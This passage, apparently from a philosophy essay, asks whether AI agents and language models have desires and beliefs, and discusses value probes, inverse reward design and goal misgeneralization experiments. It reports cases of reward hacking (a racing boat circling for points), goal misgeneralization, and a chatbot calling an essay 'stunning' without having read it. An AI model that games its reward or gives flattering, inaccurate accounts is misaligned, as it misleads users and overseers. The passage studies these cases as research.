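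In the formal model, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of each step. The agent can't observe $\theta$. It starts with probabilities $b_t(\theta)$ for the different possibilities, and after each step it receives an observation $o_{t+1}$, such as a reward signal, and updates them:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

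It then estimates the value of a state by averaging over the possibilities:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\, V^*_\theta(s)$$

where $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the best expected total of basic value from $s$ if $\theta$ is correct. Commenting on a forum as paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx describes standard temporal-difference learning as the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows this.

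The model explains why an agent might refuse to reward itself. Suppose the robot thinks that either parcels or tags have basic value, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. It also thinks that the scanner has a 90% chance of logging +1 for something valuable and a 10% chance for something worthless. If it finds a loose tag and the scanner logs +1, its probability that tags have basic value rises to 0.9. Now suppose instead that it presses a test button that makes the scanner log +1. The button would do this whether parcels or tags were valuable, so the robot's probabilities stay at 0.5. Pressing it gives the robot no reason to think that anything good has happened. De Font-Reaulx compares self-administered reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause.

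This protection depends on the agent knowing where the signal came from. A simpler agent can use the observation as its reward in temporal-difference learning, and in simple settings its estimates will converge to the right values if the signal is correct on average. But if basic value is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the agent will learn to value the wrong things. Most current reinforcement learners don't represent their reward as evidence of anything, so the result about rational agents doesn't automatically apply to them.

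Evidentialism explains how value estimates can aim at accuracy and also guide action. It also gives the agent one stable target. However, it doesn't explain what would satisfy the agent's desires. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and doesn't require anything in the world to match it. De Font-Reaulx's example is Kurt, whose behaviour we can explain by saying that he pursues holiness, even if nothing is holy. We understand Kurt because we already know that his representations are about holiness, but we don't know what the robot's representations are about.

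The calculation with the loose tag has the same problem. If the robot believes that the scanner responds to anything red, the +1 gives it no evidence about whether tags are valuable. So what the robot comes to value depends on its beliefs about the scanner. An earlier forum post, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, makes this dependence explicit by treating beliefs about one's values as part of the same system as one's other beliefs. Success semantics can't start from that picture to work out what beliefs mean, though it may be a sensible picture of how people learn what they like.

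### Value neurons in language models

Even if value estimates can be desires, a language model has such desires only if something in the network tracks value. Xu and colleagues looked for this in models that solve maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They used temporal-difference learning to train a value probe, a small two-layer network, to predict the final reward from the activity of one layer of the model.

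Xu and colleagues then removed inputs from the probe, starting with those it weighted least. Each input was one coordinate of the layer's activity, which they call a neuron. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the probe could still predict about as well from less than 1% of the neurons. It could do this before the model had written any of its answer, though these early predictions were only moderately accurate. They found similar "value neurons" in several other models and on tests of coding, science and following instructions.

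To test whether the model uses these neurons, they set the top 1% in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero and ran it on MATH500, a set of maths problems on which its normal accuracy was 75.2%. They compared this with zeroing random neurons, neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token, neurons with large weights, and neurons chosen by Wanda, an established pruning method. The table gives the accuracy after each change, in per cent.

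| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token | Large weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also reduced accuracy on two other reasoning tests, from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC. It did little harm to factual recall, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

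The researchers also found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. Activity in one such neuron rose when the model made an important step and fell when it made a mistake. Using a probe of these neurons to choose among continuations gave an average accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice. Removing value neurons in earlier layers made the dopamine neurons worse at predicting these changes.

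Xu and colleagues call the removal experiments preliminary. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons might be unusually active ones whose removal could damage the model whatever they represent. The layer 5 result, where the model got almost everything wrong, strengthens this worry. The recall test used layer 2, where performance on MATH500 fell least. A long chain of reasoning may also be easier to disrupt than a short factual answer.

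### Wanting or confidence of success

Even if the value neurons do what Xu and colleagues suspect, they seem to track the model's chance of getting the right answer. That is different from wanting the right answer, since someone can badly want to win a race and expect to lose it. The researchers chose a correct answer as the only outcome that counted as success in these experiments, so the results can't separate how much the model wants a correct answer from how likely it is to produce one. Xu and colleagues themselves use the neurons to predict confidence. On average, the neurons were a better predictor than question length, but on the smallest model, question length was better on both tests.

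Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, provide more direct evidence that such representations are about confidence. They generated conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule, such as including a dash, from feedback of +1 or −1. They then found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activity by comparing the activity before and after the assistant satisfied the rule. Pushing the activity one way along this direction made the model more confident in its answers to maths problems and less likely to change course, while pushing it the other way had the opposite effects.

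Jiang and colleagues next trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The share of trials in which that word had the highest value after the assistant chose it rose from 21% to 36.2%. This could be a sign that the model had come to want to say the word, but the researchers conclude that the direction reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is. The value didn't rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's list, and raising the word's value there didn't make the model choose it more often.

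Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found a related direction by training models to move through a maze of emoji. The models were rewarded for landing on one emoji and punished for landing on another, and the results held when the two were swapped. The direction tracked whether the models' answers to maths and general knowledge questions were correct, even among answers with similar confidence, so it seems to represent more than confidence. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, another presentation of the same work, interprets the direction as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Han doubts that the models like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team didn't test this rigorously. An estimate of how well the system is doing also presupposes that it has goals, so the estimate can't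 be what gives it those goals.

The best evidence for something like wanting comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two tasks, scored how much the model preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activity. The probe predicted preferences on new topics, and its scores changed when a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese. Its scores were normally higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but this reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona.

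Gilg and colleagues could also control which task Gemma-3-27B chose. They added the probe's direction to the model's activity on one task's words and subtracted it on the other's. The model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task received the addition, and a random direction had no effect. Jiang and colleagues failed to get this result with their value axis. A state that attaches to an option and makes the model choose it passes the first two tests for the desire role, and it can go unsatisfied if the model has to do the other task.

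However, the same method didn't produce comparable control in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe also gives higher scores to true statements than to false ones, so it may partly measure agreement. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models make many evaluative judgements along one dominant dimension. According to Gilg and colleagues, this dimension also controls judgements of truth. If so, these models may not separate liking something from accepting it as true in the way success semantics requires.

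The third test also remains a problem. Because we can read the two tasks, we can say that Gemma prefers solving a maths problem to writing an insult. But the probe's direction makes the model favour one internal representation over another, and would do so whatever those representations were about. We therefore need to know what the model's representations of the tasks mean before we can specify what would satisfy the preference.

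## The view that the designer's intentions supply the desire

We may not know what the robot's internal states represent, but we can ask its designer what the robot is for. The designer wanted parcels delivered and rewarded red tags only as a convenient sign of parcels. Perhaps this intention can serve as the desire. If so, a left turn succeeds if it gets a parcel delivered, so L is a belief that there is a parcel on the left. The belief is false when a scrap of red card triggers it.

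### Why a coding slip doesn't change the purpose

People write reward functions to get something other than the reward, and when a reward function contains a mistake, we normally judge success by what its designer wanted. Suppose a programmer mistypes a number, and the scanner logs +1 for pink wrapping paper. We would say that the reward was wrong and correct it, not that the robot's purpose now includes finding wrapping paper. If the reward set the standard of success, it's hard to see how it could be wrong.

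The designer's intention also settles questions that the training record leaves open. It distinguishes parcels from tags, although the two always came together in training, and it still applies after engineers remove the scanner. The robot can fail to satisfy it. The designer can tell us what the intention is, so we don't first have to work out what the robot believes. A full theory would still have to explain what gives the designer's own desires their content, but that problem already arises for human desires in general.

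### Alice, Bob and the tasks that no reward conveys

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the designer's aim from the reward with a thought experiment. Alice has to decide on a task for Bob, a learning agent that maximizes reward, and then find a reward that will get him to do it. Her task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks of each kind.

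One of their examples is like the earlier case of the designer who wants one left turn and one right turn, in either order. Suppose Bob passes the same two forks on every trip, whichever way it turns. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first fork, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the rewards at the second. The four possible policies have these values:

$$V(LR) = a_L + \gamma b_R \qquad V(RL) = a_R + \gamma b_L$$

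$$V(LL) = a_L + \gamma b_L \qquad V(RR) = a_R + \gamma b_R$$

The two values in the top row have the same sum as the two in the bottom row. If Alice gives LR and RL the highest value, the top row adds up to twice that value. The bottom row must add up to the same amount, which is possible only if LL and RR also have the highest value. So she can't make the two policies she wants optimal without making the other two optimal as well.

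Such tasks aren't especially rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so Alice needs to know where Bob will work.

Alice could solve the problem either by including a record of earlier turns in the state or by using a reward with more than one number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. For the two forks, one number could count left turns and another right turns, and Alice could ask for at least one of each.

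These results support the distinction between what a designer wants and what the reward conveys. But they are awkward for the view that Alice's intention is literally Bob's desire. If she has to use a single Markov reward, it can't rank LR and RL above both LL and RR. On that view, Bob's desire would then include a detail that the reward could not convey.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about the reward its designer intended. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the designers' real standards, in the environment they have in mind. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to work backwards:

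$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}}}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

$w$ is a candidate for the intended reward, written as a list of weights on features such as grass and dirt. The written reward is $\tilde{w}$, and the training environment is $\tilde{M}$. $\tilde{\phi}$ is how much of each feature a robot following the written reward would encounter in training, so $w^\top \tilde{\phi}$ measures how much the designer would like that behaviour if $w$ were what she wanted. $\beta$ reflects how good she is at writing rewards, and $P(w)$ is the robot's initial probability for the candidate. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. A candidate therefore becomes more probable if, for a designer who wanted it, the written reward would have been a good choice compared with the alternatives.

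In their main example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. For simplicity, suppose she could have written only two rewards. One penalizes grass and sends the robot along a dirt path, and the other ignores grass and sends it over a lawn. If she minds about the grass, the path is worth 1 to her and the lawn 0. If she doesn't, the values are reversed. Let $\beta$ be 2. The probability that she writes the reward that penalizes grass is $e^2/(e^2 + e^0)$, or about 0.88, if she minds, and about 0.12 if she doesn't. If she writes that reward, a robot that started with even odds should now be 88% sure that she minds.

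Alice never thought about lava, and there was none in training. Under one candidate, she doesn't care about lava, and under another, crossing it subtracts 20 from a route's value. Every route in training has the same value under both, so the exponential and $\tilde{Z}$ are also the same, and the evidence doesn't support one over the other. If the robot gave the second candidate a probability of 10% before seeing the evidence, it still does afterward.

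Suppose the robot comes to some lava, where the direct route is worth 6 if lava is harmless and −14 if it isn't, and a detour is worth 2 either way. If the written reward has no lava penalty, a robot that takes it literally will drive straight through. A robot that averages over the candidates will too, because the direct route's average value is $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times (-14) = 4$, which is more than 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case among the candidates it considered. This favours the detour, because its worst case is 2 and the direct route's is −14.

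In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no built-in category for lava. It also tended to avoid good surprises. They give the example of a giant pot of gold.

Another of their tests resembles the problem of tags and parcels. Two sensors' readings always matched in training but later differed for some places, and the robot went to a target where they matched. A robot at our fork that used this method would prefer a tagged parcel to a loose tag or an untagged parcel. But it couldn't work out that the designer wanted parcels, because the written reward would have been an equally good choice in training whether the designer wanted parcels or tags.

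The designer may not have a definite intention about every new case either. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as something the designer knows implicitly. This is plausible for lava, since Alice would obviously object if asked. Our designer is less likely to have an implicit view about whether an empty parcel should count.

A robot that used inverse reward design would arguably have a desire of its own, to bring about whatever Alice wants, much as an assistant may want to give an employer whatever the employer wants. Alice's intention would be what the desire was about, not the desire itself. Such a robot would also have to represent possible intentions, which the original robot at the fork does not do. Success semantics would still have to explain what makes one of the inverse-reward-design robot's weights a weight on grass.

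### Whether the content is only derived

If the designer's intention gives L its content, then that content is derived, meaning that L has it only because of someone else's intentions or interpretation. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses the example of a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature only because designers and users interpret it that way. This result is disappointing for success semantics, which was supposed to explain how a creature's own states come to be about things.

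Derived content may still be genuine content. Wheeler (2025) argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that a language model's words refer to things because of what its designers intended. Wheeler shares an e-mail account with a son who is also called Samuel, and their bank sends automatic messages to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either in mind. General intentions and a working system are enough. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can display a truth without having any intentions, because somebody designed it to. Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, and that its sentences are true or false because they largely succeeded.

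This differs from Steffen Koch's earlier proposal that a model picks up names from its training texts much as people pick up names from each other. Wheeler objects that training uses the texts only as data about which words follow which. Someone could likewise count how often "and" appears in philosophy books without caring what the books claim.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the outputs have meanings. In one of their examples, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, thinking it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention helps to determine what "bat" means. They then argue that language models have no such intentions. On their view, we only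 pretend that the outputs mean something, as we might with an ant's trail that happened to look like a sentence.

Part of their evidence about models is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment. This is true of the model's input, but later layers combine each word with the surrounding text, so the two uses can produce quite different internal activity. Their conclusion about intentions could still be right, since different activity isn't the same as an intention to refer to an animal.

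*Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) defends the idea that a model's text can derive its meaning from human writing, as a photocopy does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves the author's text, whereas a language model produces new text without being sensitive to what the old text meant. If a community's language had the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and the statistics of its writing were the same, a model trained on that writing would plausibly end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English.

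Wheeler could accept this. The designers in that community would intend the model to answer in their language, so the same outputs would mean something else, just as "20" on a dial can mean degrees Fahrenheit or Celsius. This seems a good answer for words, but it is less satisfying for beliefs because the two models would process everything identically and differ only in what the people around them meant.

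We can explain what a model's words mean without explaining what the model believes. A parking machine, for example, can print a true sentence without believing it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences can have their ordinary meanings without the chatbot having any intentions, since human language also depends on social conventions and mechanical processing. They treat it as a separate question whether Claude itself *means* that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it outputs those words.

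### Designers who want different things

Suppose the robot has two designers. One wants parcels delivered, and the other wants the tags back so that staff can reuse them. They agree to reward tags because this suits them both. When the robot later heads for a loose tag, L is false by the first designer's standard and true by the second's. We could use the intentions of whoever wrote the code, but that person may only have been following instructions. We could also look for a shared intention, as Wheeler does with the bank and its customers. But these two share only the plan to reward tags, so we would again be relying on the reward to supply the desire.

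*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a way to combine rewards that designers write separately for different environments. It treats each reward as an observation, as inverse reward design does, which makes sense if a single aim lies behind them all. If there isn't one, the combined reward might give half a point for a parcel and half a point for a tag, which neither designer wanted.

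The problem is worse for language models, because engineers often train them on the preferences of thousands of raters. Imagine three raters who rank a brief answer, a detailed answer and a friendly answer:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |
| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Brief |
| 3 | Friendly | Brief | Detailed |

Two of the three prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to friendly, and two prefer friendly to brief. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its scores can't match all three majorities. Stone and Stojnić make a related point against talk of "shared values" by citing Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method for combining people's rankings can meet certain plausible fairness conditions unless one person dictates the result. Engineers can still average the ratings and get a usable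 reward, but the average needn't match anything anyone intended.

Perhaps only the company's intentions supply the desire, and the raters are just a means of carrying them out. AI developers have written that they want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports their own mistakes. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, and it called the essay "stunning" without having retrieved the text. By the company's standard, this was a failure, and the training that encouraged it was a larger version of the slip with the wrapping paper. The company's intentions give fair grounds for criticizing the model, but they don't explain why it praised the essay.

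### Doing the wrong thing well

A different slip by the programmer shows why this matters for belief. Suppose there is always a parcel down exactly one of the two corridors, and the programmer types −1 where the designer wanted +1. Training now teaches the robot to turn right whenever L is active, and L is still active exactly when the parcel is on the left. The designer still wants parcels delivered, and turning right would achieve this if the parcel were on the right. So on this view L is a belief that the parcel is on the right, and it is false every time. The view therefore implies that the robot reliably avoids parcels by always being wrong about where they are.

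Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a real case with the same structure, a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of winning the race, and the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that throws out dust so that it can collect more. If we assume that the boat wants to win, the states that guide its steering are false on every lap. Yet they reliably take it to the points, and false beliefs don't usually lead to such consistent success. The same states are true if we assume instead that the boat wants points, and their truth helps to explain how it gets them.

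A defender of the designer's standard can say that the boat is malfunctioning, which seems right and would be a good reason to retrain it. But *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a trained agent may not adopt the goal its reward function represents. The same is true of the intention behind the reward. Knowing where the points are helps us predict where the boat will steer next, but knowing that the designer wanted it to win the race doesn't.

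## The view that the learned goal is the desire, even when it differs from the reward

If the boat's steering makes more sense when we assume it wants points, perhaps the desire is the learned goal, meaning the outcome the trained policy steers towards. A policy that has learned to pursue something other than the reward should then have beliefs about how to get that other thing.

To identify this outcome, we need to see what the policy does in varied circumstances. Suppose the robot at the fork finds another route when a door is shut, waits when a trolley blocks the corridor, and ends up at a parcel each time. The goal of reaching parcels explains all of these actions, so a turn that leads to an empty room is a failure. The learned goal might even be reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing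 what language models believe about their graders.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence that a learned goal can differ from the reward comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and no reward for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching the coin.

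The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues, in new circumstances, a goal that matched the reward only in training. The designers coded the reward correctly, since they wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so.

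The agent did hit the coin fairly often on its way past. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of the levels, and it was much less likely to skip the coin in the tests. The formula for the reward was the same, so it can't explain why one agent goes for the coin and the other runs past it. On the view that the learned goal is the desire, the two agents have different desires, so similar internal states in them could be different beliefs.

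"The end of the level" is still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. But the critic that had helped to train the agent assigned the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So the critic was a poor guide to what the policy was doing, even though the two networks had learned from the same rewards and shared most of their layers.

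### An agent that follows its partner

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a failure that nobody had designed. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In some training episodes, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone.

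Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, incurred penalties repeatedly, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so in principle it could have detected the penalties and tried another order.

Nobody had rewarded the agent for following its partner. But its training included a secondary task, predicting where the partner was, which may have made following the partner easier than discovering the correct order.

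### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

These experiments showed that an agent can learn an unintended goal, but they didn't predict which one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the goal from the training. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black diamond. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and counted which object it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

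Training placed no constraint on these choices, yet they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that a bigger difference in score meant a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

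They explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. If all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object changes the list of feature values $w$ approximately like this:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{c - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the object and a 0 for every other feature, and $c$ is the value at which training stops raising the object's value. Suppose $c$ is 4, and an agent with no preferences trains on red crosses. Red and cross each get a value of 2. If the agent then trains on red diamonds, these already have a value of 2 because they are red, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to diamond. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for diamond. The agent should therefore prefer a red cross, worth 5, to a red diamond, worth 4, even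 though it was last rewarded for red diamonds.

The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. They also used only mazes, one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent.

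If these results hold more widely, a learned goal is often a ranking that covers many objects. This suits success semantics, since a belief can then combine with a preference for red things on one occasion and for crosses on another. But the results don't show that the agents see the objects correctly. Brown and Young found that training on one feature sometimes raised the value of another, an effect they call "feature confusion". An agent that learned to find red crosses and now goes to green ones may like crosses of any colour, or it may mistake the green ones for red.

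### Two readings of running past the coin

The same question arises for the CoinRun agent. Right after the agent passes a coin in the middle of the level, an internal state keeps it running. The table shows how that state's content, by Whyte's first principle, depends on what we take the desire to be.

| Desire | Content of the state | Coin at the end | Coin already passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand end | The end is ahead | True | True |
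| Get the coin | The coin is ahead | True | False |

Running past the coin is a success based on a true belief if the agent wants to reach the end, but a failure caused by a false belief about where the coin is if the agent wants the coin. Both readings fit everything the agent does in these levels, as two readings fitted Ramsey's chicken.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. If we know what a dog wants, we can learn a lot about its beliefs from what it does. With an AI system, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two could explain its actions. Formal work on inferring goals from behaviour has found the same problem.

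*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination. If correcting the map would make the drone deliver the pizza properly, we have good reason to say it had a false belief. The CoinRun agent is a harder case because it doesn't come with a labelled map that we could correct.

### Moving the coin and giving feedback

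One way to separate the readings is to put the coin where the agent can see it, because someone who wants a coin and sees one nearby will usually go and get it. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, the coin was already on the screen. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's average reward. The agent apparently ignores the coin, which seems to favour the reading that it wants to reach the end.

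But perhaps the CoinRun agent does want the coin and identifies it by its usual location. Suppose you have always met a contact under the station clock and don't know their face. If they stand by the ticket office one day, you will walk past them to the clock, even though you want to meet them and not just to stand under a clock.

If you went to meet someone and nobody came, you would look around or ask someone, which would show us what you wanted. The CoinRun agent never turns back to search for the coin, and even goes through the wall. This would be strong evidence that a person didn't want the coin, but it is weak evidence about the agent because its network has no memory. The agent chooses each action from the current image alone, so a long, unsuccessful search can't change what it does next.

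A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues is hard to interpret for a similar reason. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. It may have wanted yellow things, or wanted the line and mistaken the gem for it.

Feedback is a better test when an agent can use it. The agent with the partner bot has a memory and receives its penalties as an input. If it wanted to visit the spheres in the right order and believed that its partner knew the way, the penalties should have changed its mind. It kept following, which suggests that following had become the goal. However, its partners in training were never wrong, so it never had the chance to learn that a penalty could be evidence against a partner. It may have kept a false belief about its partner, as people do when they have never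 learned to interpret the evidence against what they believe.

Retraining the agent doesn't show whether it had a false belief or a misdirected desire, because retraining could correct either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a kind of agent in which we could change one without the other. Such an agent plans with a transition model, which predicts the results of its actions, and a reward model, which scores those results. If its mistakes come from bad predictions, improving the transition model should reduce them, but if the reward model is biased, better predictions may make the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. We would have to look inside the CoinRun agent to find out whether it has similar parts.

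### Reading a map from a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for false beliefs inside a language model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They also trained a probe to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity. The probe got around 70% of the squares right. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but placed the walls imprecisely.

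The researchers then checked the model's wrong moves against the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of them would have been right if that map had been accurate. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This is the kind of evidence we need to separate a false belief from a different desire, but it has weaknesses. Some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by luck. Across all its moves, the model was right on the decoded map 82.5% of the time and on the true map about 87% of the time, so the probe may be adding errors. Changing the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probe read it, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers edited all the layers together, at the words describing the grid or just before the answer.

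*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) adds other possible explanations for a bad move by the same model. The model may prefer the wrong squares, or it may have adequate beliefs and preferences but fail to act on them. The study estimates the model's preferences from its choices and separately decodes its beliefs from its internal activity, giving evidence about two sides of the triad instead of one.

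However, the researchers in both studies had to choose what the probes would detect. They trained a probe to detect a wall from activity that occurred when walls were present, so the probe identifies contents by correlation. Under success semantics, the content would instead be the arrangement of the grid that makes the model's moves succeed, and that depends on the model's goal.

### Editing the location of the cheese

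Editing a network's internal states can show what those states do. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

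About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. Raising a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even when the maze had no cheese. They also copied the activity of all eleven channels from other mazes. At the point where the mouse had to choose between cheese and corner, this changed its most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

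These channels, which Mini and colleagues call goal representations, seem to represent where the cheese is rather than the mouse's desire for it. Raising an activation gives the mouse something like a false belief that there is cheese in an empty square, and whatever makes it approach cheese then moves it toward that square.

Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and in most of the examples they examined, it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The mouse could instead have wanted cheese less, but adding the vector didn't make it any keener. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, and a desire for cheese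 shouldn't depend on that.

They had more success with something that might be a desire. Adding a "top-right vector" attracted the mouse to the corner, perhaps by raising the priority of going there. But they had made this vector by opening a path to the far corner and recording how the network's activity changed, so adding it could have given the mouse the false impression that there was further to go. Subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse less interested in the corner.

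If the mouse approaches cheese, we can say what the eleven channels are about. Their activity leads to success when the square they mark contains cheese, and we can produce errors by editing them. So we can find belief-like states without finding a separate state that is the desire. The desire may be spread through the rest of the network, in whatever makes the mouse go to the marked square.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

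Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found more elaborate states in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had no built-in model of the game. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets.

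The agent also revised these routes. In some levels, the probes first showed a short route that wouldn't work and then a longer one that would. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

To find out whether the agent used the plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited its internal activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never use and to point it towards the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in per cent for edits to each of the network's three layers, with edits based on untrained probes for comparison.

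| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
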